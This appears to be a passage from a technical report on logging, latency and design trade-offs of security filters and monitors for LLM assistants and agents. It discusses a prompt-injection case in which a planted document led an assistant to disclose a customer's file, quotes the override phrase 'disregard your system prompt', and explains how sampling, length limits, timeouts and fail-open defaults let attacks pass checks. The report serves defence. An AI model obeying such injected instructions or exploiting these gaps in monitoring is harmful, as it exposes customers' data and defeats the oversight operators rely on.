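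The system can also log each time an employee opens stored content, along with the reason. This adds almost no work to an investigation and discourages employees from looking out of curiosity. But it doesn't stop a thief with stolen credentials, or reduce the amount of data at risk or the amount a court could demand.

Sampling protects privacy well because most messages never enter the log, but it hinders an investigation the most. The table shows the chance that a random sample contains the evidence in the disclosure case. The two decisive requests are the prompt with the planted instruction and the later prompt with customer 1177's file. The last column covers the 15 conversations that included the document, counting one request from each.

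| Share of requests in the sample | One decisive request | Both decisive requests | At least one of 15 requests with the document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | more than 99.9% |

With a 1% sample, an attack would have to appear in about 300 requests before the shop had a 95% chance of storing one of them. Sampling whole conversations instead of separate requests would raise the 0.01% to 1%, which is still far too low. The 10% sample would probably include the document, which might be enough to identify the cause, but the shop still couldn't tell from the sample which customers to warn.

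A better way to store less is to choose conversations by what the assistant did. If the shop kept every conversation in which the assistant opened a customer's file, it would have all three conversations with an improper lookup, even if the classifier rated them harmless. It would still miss harm that involves no tool, such as dangerous advice about a product.

Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their records to save money, which can accidentally remove evidence. OpenTelemetry recommends that code for uploading content to separate storage run whether or not the monitoring system keeps the record of that call. But that record normally holds the reference to the content, so if the record is discarded, there must be another way to find the content, such as an index by session and time.

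### Records that expire before anyone looks

Deleting text after a short period limits what a thief can take. Companies usually combine this with a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may be relevant to an investigation or lawsuit. A hold can't recover text the company has already deleted.

Suppose the shop deletes everything after 30 days, and the supplier's document had been in use for 60 days when the customer complained. A hold on deletion that day would save the second month's conversations, but the first month's would already be gone, so the shop couldn't tell whose details the assistant had disclosed then.

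The shop would lose less evidence if it deleted only the text after 30 days and kept document versions, tool calls and filter decisions for six months. The investigator would then know which conversations included the document and whose files the assistant opened, but not whether its answers disclosed anything. The shop could warn the few customers who might be affected. The remaining records would still be personal data, but they would contain no card numbers or medical details if the shop also redacted the tool calls.

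The Copilot fault shows that discovery can take much longer than 30 days. Bargury had disclosed it by August 2024, but most customers could have learned of it only from Korman's article a year later. A company that kept its records for 180 days could then have looked back only to February 2025. To find out who had opened a file before that, it would have needed a separate source with older records.

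Logged text can also be kept too long. AWS says invocation logs are stored until the customer deletes the logging configuration, so a company that turns on logging needs to set its own time limit.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. The shop's support assistant is probably not high-risk, but a tool that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would be.

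The duties apply to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and to deployers, which use one in their work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
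| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. Article 12 doesn't list particular fields for most systems, so a company might comply without storing prompts, responses or filter decisions. Its investigators could then lack the evidence they need.

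It is also unclear whether the duty to keep logs covers a proxy. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to logs that the high-risk system itself generates, and a proxy from another supplier may not count as part of that system. Where the duty applies, keeping logs for 180 days would fall slightly short of the six-month minimum, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. Banks and other financial institutions with record-keeping duties under EU financial law must keep the logs as part of those records.

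None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Older guidance gives earlier dates because, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

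Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act set a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed number of days, but its Article 5 requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. A company therefore can't justify storing every prompt for years by pointing to the AI Act. It has to explain why it needs the text and how long an investigation might reasonably take to begin. The GDPR's limits also apply to assistants that aren't high-risk, which the AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't cover.

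## How filtering delays a conversation

Keeping a forensic record adds almost no delay for the customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues' tamper-evident log took about 48 microseconds per event. Inspection typically takes tens of milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long, because a classifier or LLM judge has to process the text before the proxy can release it. Whether the customer notices depends on when in the conversation the delay occurs.

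### How to measure delay

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most chat applications stream the answer, showing each token as it arrives. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token, and inter-token latency is the delay between successive tokens. Total time runs from the request to the last token. If the first token arrives after 0.5 seconds and the rest follow every 20 milliseconds, a 160-token answer takes about 3.7 seconds in total.

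An average can hide slow requests, so engineers also report percentiles. P90 and P99 are the delays that 90% and 99% of requests do not exceed. If the P99 is two seconds, up to 10 of every 1,000 requests are delayed longer than that, even if the average delay is 50 milliseconds.

Each measure also depends on where timing starts and stops. In an illustrative calculation by Gaikwad, the model alone takes 180 milliseconds to produce its first token. A gateway adds 15 milliseconds, the inbound check 45 and the outbound check 12, so the first token leaves the system after 252 milliseconds. A team that measured only at the model would miss the 72 milliseconds added by the gateway and checks.

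The position of a check determines which measures it affects:

| Check | Time to first token | Inter-token latency | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound, before the model call | Rises by the length of the check | No change | Rises by the length of the check |
| Outbound, on the complete answer | Rises by the time to write the rest of the answer, plus the check | None visible, because the text arrives all at once | Rises by one check |
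| Outbound, pausing the model after each chunk | Rises by the time to complete and check the first chunk | A pause after every chunk | Rises by all the checks |
| Outbound, while the model writes the next chunk | Rises by the time to complete and check the first chunk | Text arrives in chunks, with extra pauses only if checks are slower than writing | Rises by the last check, or more if checks are slow |

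A request that uses a tool goes through several of these checks before the customer sees anything. When the shop's assistant looks up order 4417, the proxy checks the customer's message, the model's request for the lookup, the order record and the start of the answer. At 60 milliseconds each, these four checks delay the first word by 240 milliseconds.

### Network, queue, inspection and buffering

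The delay from a check has up to four parts. The text has to travel to the machine that runs the check, and the verdict has to travel back. The text may wait in a queue while the machine handles other requests. The inspection itself takes time. The proxy may also have to buffer the text, holding it back until there is enough to check.

A faster classifier shortens the inspection and perhaps the queue, but not the network time, which can be long enough to limit which models a company can use. Pal and colleagues tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic for Uber's judge, but network and serving overhead kept the models from consistently meeting Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds. Uber therefore runs the judge on its own machines.

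To find the cause of a delay, a team can record when each request enters and leaves each component. The proxy's inbound delay, for example, is the time between when a prompt arrives and when the proxy sends it to the model. Gaikwad recommends calculating each delay from times recorded by a single component where possible, because the clocks on two machines may differ by more than the delay itself.

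A team should also measure the components separately and then together. If the model takes 180 milliseconds, and the gateway and proxy add a total of 72 when tested separately, the whole system should take about 252. A much higher result means the components slow each other down. For example, a slow proxy can cause requests to pile up in the gateway.

### Checks in sequence and in parallel

If a proxy runs checks one after another, their delays add up. In Gaikwad's example, a quick pattern filter takes 2 milliseconds, a classifier takes 12, an analysis of the answer's meaning takes 34 and a scan for personal data takes 8, for a total of 56 milliseconds.

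If checks run in parallel, the proxy waits only for the slowest one. However, checks can run in parallel only when the text they need is available. In the example, the first two layers check the prompt and the last two check the answer, which doesn't exist until the model has written it. The shortest possible delay is therefore 12 milliseconds before the model call and 34 after it, or 46 in total, a saving of only 10.

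When checks run in sequence and the classifier blocks a prompt, the proxy can stop after 14 milliseconds and skip the model call and both later checks. Running the inbound checks in parallel would start all of them on every prompt, including those the quick filter could have stopped alone.

An average over all requests can also be misleading. In another of Gaikwad's illustrations, a pattern match blocks a prompt in 3 milliseconds, while a prompt that looks suspicious but passes a deeper analysis takes 45 milliseconds. During an attack, many quick blocks would lower the average delay, even though ordinary customers waited as long as before. The shop should measure the delay for allowed messages separately.

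### Checking an answer as the model writes it

The simplest outbound check is full buffering, where the proxy collects the whole answer, checks it once and then releases it. The proxy can evaluate every sentence in context, but the customer sees nothing until the model has finished. The alternative is to check the answer in chunks, either pausing the model during each check or letting it write the next chunk in the meantime.

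Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give formulas for all three methods. *N* is the number of tokens in the answer, *M* the number of chunks, *D* the length of one check and *v* the model's speed in tokens per second. Writing the answer takes *N*/*v*. The total times are:

- One check at the end: *N*/*v* + *D*
- A pause for every check: *N*/*v* + *MD*
- Checks that overlap with writing: *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1)Δ + *D*

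In the last formula, Δ is the part of each check that doesn't overlap with the model's writing. A chunk takes *N*/(*Mv*) to write, so Δ = *D* − *N*/(*Mv*), or zero if that is negative. The formula includes the final *D* because the model has no text left to write during the last check.

In the researchers' test data, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. If we assume that the model writes 50 tokens a second, the answer takes 3.2 seconds to write and each ten-token chunk takes 0.2 seconds. The results are:

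| Method | First text appears after | Time between chunks | Total time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One check at the end | 3.236 s | None, all text arrives at once | 3.236 s |
| A pause for every check | 0.236 s | 0.236 s | 3.776 s |
| Overlapping checks | 0.236 s | 0.2 s | 3.236 s |

Overlapping checks let the customer start reading three seconds earlier than one final check does, and they take no longer in total. The first text still appears later than it would without a filter, because the proxy has to hold ten tokens before it can check them. Streaming inspection leaves time to first token unchanged only if the proxy releases the first tokens unchecked, though Gaikwad's draft describes it as having no effect on that time.

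The advantage depends on the speed of the check. At 50 tokens a second, a check that takes less than 0.2 seconds finishes before the next chunk is written. If the shop used an LLM judge that took half a second, each check would overrun by 0.3 seconds. The first text would still appear after 0.7 seconds, but the whole answer would take 8.2 seconds with overlapping checks or 11.2 with pauses, more than twice the 3.7 seconds needed with full buffering and one final check.

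A faster model can cause the same problem. A 36-millisecond check can finish while the model writes the next tokens only if the model writes no more than about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the formula gives an added delay of about 107 milliseconds (Yu and colleagues report 102.5), compared with 576 milliseconds for checks that pause the model.

These figures are calculated from recorded answers, not measured on a running service. They leave out network delay, queueing time and the time the model takes to process the prompt. They also use the same average time for every check, although later checks process more text and some will be unusually slow.

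### More checks, more chances to be wrong

A proxy that checks an answer 16 times has 16 chances to block it wrongly. Yu and colleagues therefore count a harmless answer as a false positive if the filter flags it at any point. SentGuard flagged an average of 7.4% of harmless answers across five benchmarks.

A filter trained on complete answers can do much worse on fragments. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 of 95.3 on complete answers in the researchers' own dataset. When it checked the same kind of answer sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at least once. Running an existing outbound filter on every chunk could therefore deliver answers faster but block many more harmless ones.

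Chunk checks save time on harmful answers because the model can stop early. SentGuard reached its decision after 5% to 27% of the answer, depending on the benchmark, which saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, or 1.3 to 9 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Ordinary customers don't benefit, because the model finishes their answers anyway.

### Can a check keep up with every token?

Some filters check every token. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe one such filter, StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. To test whether it could keep up with the model, they divided the time for one check by the time the model takes to write one token. If the ratio is below 1, each check finishes before the model has written the next token.

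The researchers tested seven versions of the filter, which took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per check. They compared these with a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3:

| Model that writes the answer | Time per token | Ratio for the fastest filter | Ratio for the slowest filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 9.8 ms | 0.243 | 0.969 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 99.2 ms | 0.024 | 0.096 |

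All the filters kept up on average, but the slowest finished only 0.3 milliseconds before the small model's next token (a ratio of 0.969), so a slight slowdown would make it fall behind. These results are averages over 100 runs per set-up on Nvidia H100 chips. The tests did not cover many simultaneous users or network delay between the proxy and the filter.

The ratio of checking time to generation time per token matters most if the application shows text without waiting for the verdict. Kavumba and colleagues estimate how many tokens a user sees after the one that triggers a block by rounding the ratio up and subtracting one. A 60-millisecond check on the small Llama model would have a ratio of about 6.1, so the user would see six more tokens, which could be most of a phone number. The user would see even more if the filter checked every token in turn, because it would fall about 50 milliseconds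 further behind with each one.

Harmful text can still appear when the ratio is below 1. In their tests of streamed answers, Kavumba and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only after two consecutive warnings, to avoid reacting to a single mistaken warning. A proxy with the same rule would have to hold back at least one token or show one that the filter had already flagged.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, measured a filter that holds back every token until it has checked it. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B a 1,000-token prompt and had it write 1,024 tokens, with and without the filter:

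| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to first token | 103.5 ms | 127.2 ms |
| Average time per later token | 18.8 ms | 21.1 ms |
| Total time | 19.32 s | 21.71 s |

Filtering increased the total time by 12.4%. Almost all of the increase came from the 2.3 milliseconds the filter added to each token, which a reader would hardly notice in streamed text. The delay before the first token was only 24 milliseconds. Prompt length made little difference to the added time per token, which stayed between 2.31 and 2.35 milliseconds for prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens.

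The filter needed about an eighth of the time the model took to write a token, so it would easily have kept up by StreamGuard's measure. The answer still took longer because Wei and colleagues did not run the filter and the model at the same time.

An ordinary proxy couldn't use this filter because the filter reads the model's internal activations, which a company using OpenAI's or Anthropic's API can't access. The measurement also covers only one request at a time and excludes the network, so it doesn't show how much the filter would slow a busy server.

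### Deciding first and explaining later

An LLM judge can take much longer to explain a decision than to make it. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a judge from the vendor FutureAGI that writes its label before its explanation. The proxy acts as soon as the label is complete, and the explanation goes to the log when it is ready.

| Type of input | Median time to label | P99 time to label | Median time to full explanation |
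|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text | 65 ms | 77 ms | 653 ms |
| Image | 107 ms | 126 ms | 738 ms |
| Audio | 105 ms | 381 ms | 701 ms |

A customer waits about 65 milliseconds per message instead of 653, and investigators still get a written reason, which Uber's judge doesn't provide. However, the judge that wrote the reason had already chosen the label, so the reason may justify the decision without describing how the judge reached it.

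This method wouldn't work for a judge that reasons before it decides, because the proxy would have to wait for the reasoning. In FutureAGI's tests, reasoning first didn't improve accuracy. On written prompt injections, the version that reasoned first had an F1 of 94.1, compared with 94.8 for the version that explained afterwards and 96.6 for the one that gave only a label.

The timings run from when the input is submitted to when the label is returned or the explanation ends. Avinash and colleagues give no request rate, so the delays could be longer on a busy service. FutureAGI trained a separate add-on to the judge for each of four risks: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. If each timing covers one risk, as it appears to, running all four checks in sequence would delay a text message by about 260 milliseconds.

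### What happens under load

A busy server can respond more slowly than a quiet one, and the delay usually appears first in the slowest requests. When requests arrive at irregular times, several sometimes come at once and some have to wait. Most requests avoid these moments, so median latency may barely change while P99 latency rises.

Uber's load test shows this pattern. Pal and colleagues sent between 5 and 50 requests a second to the company's judge on a single accelerator, a chip for running AI models. The median delay stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds and the P90 between 57 and 61. The P99 rose from 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second to 104 at 50, crossing 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second.

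The judge met Uber's target of a P90 below 100 milliseconds at every request rate. But at 50 requests a second, the slowest 1% of requests, or 1,800 an hour, each took at least about 104 milliseconds. Whether this matters depends on how much longer the slowest ones took, which a P99 doesn't show.

The judge is fast partly because it writes only one token, "allow" or "block". Every prompt also starts with the same instructions and policy text, which make up about 93% of the judge's input. The server caches the results of processing that text, so for each check it processes only the customer's message or the assistant's answer. A judge with a different policy for every request would lose most of this benefit.

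The load test timed only the call to the judge, with at most 4,096 tokens of input, and excluded the network and the rest of the application. An exchange with a customer needs two calls, one for the message and one for the answer. In Uber's earlier comparison of candidate models, the same model had a median delay of 95 milliseconds, about four times as long as in the load test. A company that installs the same judge on a different serving system shouldn't expect to match the lower figure.

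### Why slow checks matter more in long tasks

A delay that affects 1% of checks affects far more than 1% of long tasks. Suppose an AI agent makes 20 model calls to complete a task, and the proxy checks both the request and the response for each call, making 40 checks in total. If each check independently has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that all 40 are fast is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About 33% of such tasks therefore include at least one slow check.

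| Interaction | Number of checks | Chance of at least one slow check |
|---|---:|---:|
| One chat message and a fully buffered answer | 2 | 2% |
| One chat message and an answer in 16 chunks | 17 | 16% |
| Ten messages with fully buffered answers | 20 | 18% |
| Agent task with 20 model calls | 40 | 33% |

Like the calculation for false blocks, this one assumes that checks are independent, but slow checks tend to cluster, for example when a server is overloaded. If all 40 checks in a task were slow together or fast together, only 1% of tasks would have any slow checks, but those tasks would have 40 of them. The average would still be 0.4 slow checks per task.

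Parallel checks can also delay a conversation because the proxy waits for the slowest one. Running five at once can make a slow request up to five times as likely as with one.

A slow check does less harm if the delay is short compared with the task. Suppose a normal check takes 60 milliseconds and a slow one takes two seconds. One slow check would raise the total for the agent's 40 checks from 2.4 seconds to about 4.3. Nobody would notice that difference in a ten-minute task, but a customer waiting for a reply to a single chat message would notice a two-second pause.

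### How much delay people tolerate

There is no agreed limit on how much delay a security proxy may add. Neither Gaikwad's benchmarking draft nor its companion on terms, *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), sets one. Uber allows the judge a fixed share of the application's total processing time, reasoning that users won't notice a small share. That is a sensible engineering rule, but Pal and colleagues don't report testing what users notice.

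The response-time limits that usability expert Jakob Nielsen proposed in 1993 are only a rough guide because they come from research on other kinds of software. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, a delay of up to one second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds people turn to something else. By these limits, a 60-millisecond check is negligible by itself, but it could push a response that already takes 0.95 seconds past the one-second limit.

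A short delay can be welcome in text chat. In a 2018 experiment, Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a customer-service chatbot that paused before replying than with one that answered almost instantly. The pauses made it seem more human. People who now use chatbots every day may have different expectations, and someone who wants a quick fact may not care whether the chatbot seems human.

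People expect much faster replies in speech. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared conversations in ten languages and found that speakers answered yes-or-no questions after about 0.2 seconds on average. The averages for individual languages ranged from almost zero to about half a second. Callers may wait longer for a machine than for a person, so these figures show what feels natural rather than when callers hang up.

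None of this research tested a security filter. A shop could measure the effect directly by adding a delay for a random sample of customers and comparing how many give up or repeat their question.

### The same delay in a chatbot, a voice assistant and an agent

Suppose each check takes 100 milliseconds, including network time, and the proxy checks streamed answers in chunks. A chatbot and a voice assistant each need two checks before the answer begins, one on the request and one on the first chunk. The agent from the earlier example needs 40 checks over a ten-minute task.

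| | Chatbot | Voice assistant | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delay from checks | 0.2 s before the first text | 0.2 s before the first word | 4 s over the whole task |
| Useful comparison | 8 s between a customer's messages | 0.2 s between human speakers | 600 s for the task |
| Delay as a share of that | 2.5% | 100% | 0.7% |

In Gaikwad's example of a support chatbot, customers spend an average of eight seconds thinking between messages, so a delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters. For the voice assistant, the same delay is as long as the usual gap between turns when two people talk, and it adds to the time the assistant needs to recognise the caller's speech, write an answer and turn it into sound.

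The slowest checks are a bigger problem for voice assistants than for chatbots, which can show a typing indicator during the delay. FutureAGI's judge took 105 milliseconds to label a typical audio clip, but at least 381 milliseconds for the slowest 1%. A caller who hears nothing for an extra 0.4 seconds may assume the assistant didn't hear and start repeating the question.

Once the voice assistant starts to speak, however, the proxy has plenty of time to check the next chunk. At about 150 words a minute, ten tokens take roughly three seconds to say. A model that writes 50 tokens a second finishes the next ten-token chunk in 0.2 seconds, so a half-second check would finish long before the assistant needed the text. The shop should therefore focus on the delay at the start of each turn.

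Full buffering would add about three seconds of silence to each of the voice assistant's 160-token answers, and the chatbot's customers would see an empty screen for just as long. It would delay the agent much less, because an application normally needs the whole tool call before it can run the tool. The proxy can therefore wait for the complete call and check it once, adding only the time the check takes.

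## What teams give up to make filtering faster

Some ways of speeding up a proxy leave its decisions unchanged. Others inspect less text, use a weaker model or deliver an answer before the check ends, and these let more attacks through or shift the burden to particular customers.

### Savings that don't change the decision

Uber's judge reuses the results of processing the instructions that every prompt shares. It still applies the same policy to the same text, so it should reach the same verdict. Moving a classifier closer to the application or running two independent checks at once shouldn't change the verdict either. Stopping at the first block is also safe if one check is enough to block a request, but the log will then lack the verdicts of the skipped checks.

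To confirm that a speedup hasn't made filtering less accurate, a team can run the old and new versions on the same few thousand stored messages and compare the verdicts one by one. Comparing block rates alone is not enough, because two versions can block the same share of messages but make different mistakes.

### Smaller models and shorter text

A smaller model makes different mistakes, which don't always help attackers. The small model that Uber rejected was faster and let through fewer generic attacks than the one it chose, but it blocked many more benign requests.

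A check also finishes sooner if it reads less. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a set-up in which checks for violence, self-harm and similar content cover the latest user message. But if a parent worried about descaling fluid and someone who has just described a plan to poison a relative both ask "How much of it is dangerous?", a filter that reads only the question can't distinguish them.

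In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much context helps filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their older system used one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one that read the answer alone. A replacement that read the answer together with the prompt needed 50% more computing. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the replacement, about half as many per attempt. The ratio is uncertain because two is a small number, but the older system probably did miss attacks that only the context reveals.

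Limits on length have a similar effect. Google Cloud's Model Armor currently checks up to 10,000 tokens for prompt injections. If a longer text produces no match, it returns a result that means "execution skipped", not "no match found". The limit was 2,000 tokens until July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. At that time, longer text reduced accuracy without producing an error, so a shop could have recorded a clean result for a supplier's long document that the filter had checked poorly.

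The shop could split a 30,000-token document into three parts and check them in parallel. This would add little time, but an instruction could be split across two parts, and three checks are more likely than one to raise a false alarm.

### Cached decisions and sampled checks

A proxy can store a verdict and reuse it when the same text arrives again. Reusing a classifier's verdict is safe if everything else that affects it also matches, including any surrounding conversation, the classifier version and the policy version. If the proxy ignores the policy version, an emergency rule won't apply to texts with a stored "allow" until those verdicts expire.

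A semantic cache also matches texts with similar meanings. Gaikwad describes this method for reusing a model's answers and warns that a looser match saves more work but returns more inappropriate answers. Reusing security verdicts this way would be riskier because small differences between texts matter more. For example, a trainer's question about the phrase "disregard your system prompt" resembles an attempt to use it. Depending on which message came first, the cache could let the attack through or block the trainer.

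Reusing answers also creates a privacy risk. If all customers share one cache, an answer written for one customer could reach another who asks a similar question. A separate cache for each customer prevents this but finds fewer matches.

Sampling saves time by leaving most traffic unchecked. If a check detects 90% of attacks but runs on a random 10% of requests, it catches 9% of all attacks. That may be enough to estimate how often attacks occur, but it offers little protection. Gaikwad also describes a compromise for streamed answers, in which the proxy holds and checks the opening tokens, then spot-checks the rest. If it checked every fourth chunk after the opening, a phone number within a single later chunk would have a 75% chance of reaching the customer.

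Teams can check an answer less often and still check all of its text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* describes an interval between checks of an agent's answer, set to 50 characters by default. Raising it to 200 would reduce the checks on a 640-character answer from 13 to 4, but the customer would receive the text in larger pieces.

### Tiered checks

In a tiered proxy, fast checks run on every request and forward only suspicious ones to a slower check. Suppose signature rules take 3 milliseconds, a classifier takes 30 and an LLM judge takes 600, and 5% of requests go to the judge. The mean delay is then 3 + 30 + 0.05 × 600 = 63 milliseconds.

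Although the mean is 63 milliseconds, 95% of requests take 33 milliseconds and the other 5% take 633. The P90 is therefore 33 milliseconds and the P99 is 633, so a team that monitored only the mean and the P90 would never see the long waits.

Suppose the classifier forwards 80% of attacks and the judge catches 95% of those. Together they catch 76% of attacks (0.80 × 0.95). Of 100 attacks, 20 never reach the judge and 4 get past it. Even a perfect judge would raise the total only to 80%, so the team would gain more by improving the classifier or lowering its threshold. The last row of the table assumes that a lower threshold would forward 95% of attacks and 15% of all requests.

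| Set-up | Mean delay | Requests that wait 633 ms | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge reads everything | 633 ms | 100% | 95% |
| Judge reads 5% of requests | 63 ms | 5% | 76% |
| Judge reads 15% of requests | 123 ms | 15% | 90% |

Most of the people who wait are ordinary customers. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, the judge in the original example receives 500 messages, 80 of them attacks and 420 from ordinary customers. Some people are also delayed repeatedly. A security trainer might wait for the judge on almost every message, while someone who asks about kettles never does.

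In return, tiers can reduce false blocks. If the classifier only forwards messages and leaves the blocking to the judge, a false alarm delays the customer's answer by 600 milliseconds instead of blocking it. A team can therefore set the classifier's threshold much lower than it could if the classifier blocked messages itself.

### Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

Anthropic's results are the best evidence that a filter can use much less computing without an equal loss of protection. Its original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 (0.38%).

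The 2026 system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe that reads the model's internal activations while it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others:

| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
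|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Compute fell eightfold between the last two rows because a probe replaced the small classifier and forwarded less traffic. In the earlier tiered system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and forwarded about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute because the model has already calculated the activations, and it forwarded 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. Tiering explains only part of the earlier savings, because an updated classifier and better engineering had already cut compute by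 a factor of three.

The evidence on protection is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four, but even if the new system were no better, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the test questions and rewards changed between rounds. The tests show no sign that reducing compute weakened protection, but they can't establish that the system using the least compute is the strongest.

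The last saving probably made the service slightly worse for some users. Refusals rose from 0.036% of requests in the first tiered system to 0.05% in the second, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Refusals were still far below the original 0.38%, but most of that drop came before the tiers, when Anthropic's later version of the older design cut them to 0.073%.

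Like ADTGuard, the probe needs the model's activations, so an ordinary proxy can't use it. A proxy can still run a small classifier before a larger one, but that step only cut Anthropic's computation roughly in half. Most of the saving came from the probe, the updated classifier and better engineering. These figures measure computation rather than delay, and they cover one narrow set of dangers, so teams shouldn't expect the same results for prompt injection.

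### Fail open and fail closed

Teams that set a time limit on a check must also decide what the proxy does when the limit expires. A proxy that fails open lets traffic through if a check cannot return a decision, and one that fails closed blocks it.

Vendors differ on whether requests continue by default when a filter fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes without filtering if the filter for Azure OpenAI is down or too slow. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes a default that also continues after an error, which OpenAI calls "fail-safe" although it is failing open. The same filter can behave differently in different products. Google Cloud's Model Armor fails closed by default, blocking requests when it fails, in the assistant covered by the *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*. In Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for running models,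 requests can continue when Model Armor is unavailable, according to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*. LiteLLM's *Model Armor* describes a connection that fails closed by default, which the operator can change.

For a shopping assistant that answers questions about products, failing open is usually reasonable. Suppose the shop receives 300,000 messages a month, of which 1% are attacks, and the filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Failing closed would turn away about 297 ordinary messages to stop 3 attacks. This estimate assumes that filter failures are random. If attackers can cause them, failing open is much more dangerous. Failing open is also a poor choice once the assistant can open customer files, as the disclosure of customer 1177's details showed.

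A medical assistant is a harder case, because an unchecked answer might contain a dangerous dose, while an error message might delay care for someone with chest pain. The assistant should withhold the unchecked answer but still give the patient some help, such as a prewritten message with emergency numbers and a way to reach a nurse.

An agent that can send money should fail closed before each payment, because a transfer to a thief may be impossible to recover. Late payments can also be costly, so someone should be able to approve a blocked payment by hand. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly advises that an agent doing authorised cybersecurity work shouldn't run a sensitive action if its review times out.

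Failing closed can cause harm if it happens after the agent has acted. Suppose the agent pays a bill, and then the check on its confirmation message times out. If the user sees only an error, they may ask the agent to pay again. The application should report the payment's status in a fixed message that doesn't depend on the model.

### Timeouts that don't match

The components along a request's path often have different time limits. In Gaikwad's example, the gateway waits 10 seconds, the firewall 15 and the model server 30. The model finishes after 12 seconds, but the gateway has already sent the customer an error, so the system discards the answer. A customer who tries again adds to the load that may have caused the delay. If the service behind the gateway can run tools itself, it might issue a refund after the customer has seen the error, and a second attempt could issue another.

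The gateway's time limit should therefore be longer than the combined limits of everything behind it. With 10 seconds available, the shop might allow 0.5 seconds for the inbound check, 7 for the model and 2 for the outbound check, leaving half a second spare. When the gateway times out, it should also cancel any checks or model calls still running.

Teams sometimes shorten a check's time limit to make the service faster, which can remove most of the check's protection. If the judge in the tiered example always takes 600 milliseconds and the proxy stops waiting after 500, no judge call finishes. A proxy that fails open would then let through every attack the judge used to catch, and detection would fall from 76% to zero. If only 10% of calls overran, and attacks were no slower to judge than other messages, detection would fall to about 68%. Long texts usually take longer to check, so most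 of the extra misses would probably be in long documents.

### "Not inspected" is not "allowed"

Logging timeouts as "allowed" hides this loss. In the earlier example, the proxy flags 189 of 10,000 messages. Suppose a slow server makes a fifth of the checks time out, so the proxy inspects 8,000 messages and flags about 151. If the other 2,000 are logged as allowed, the share of flagged messages appears to fall from 1.89% to 1.51%, and the shop may conclude that attacks have become less common. If they are logged as "not inspected", staff can see that the rate among inspected messages is still 1.89% and that something is wrong with the server.

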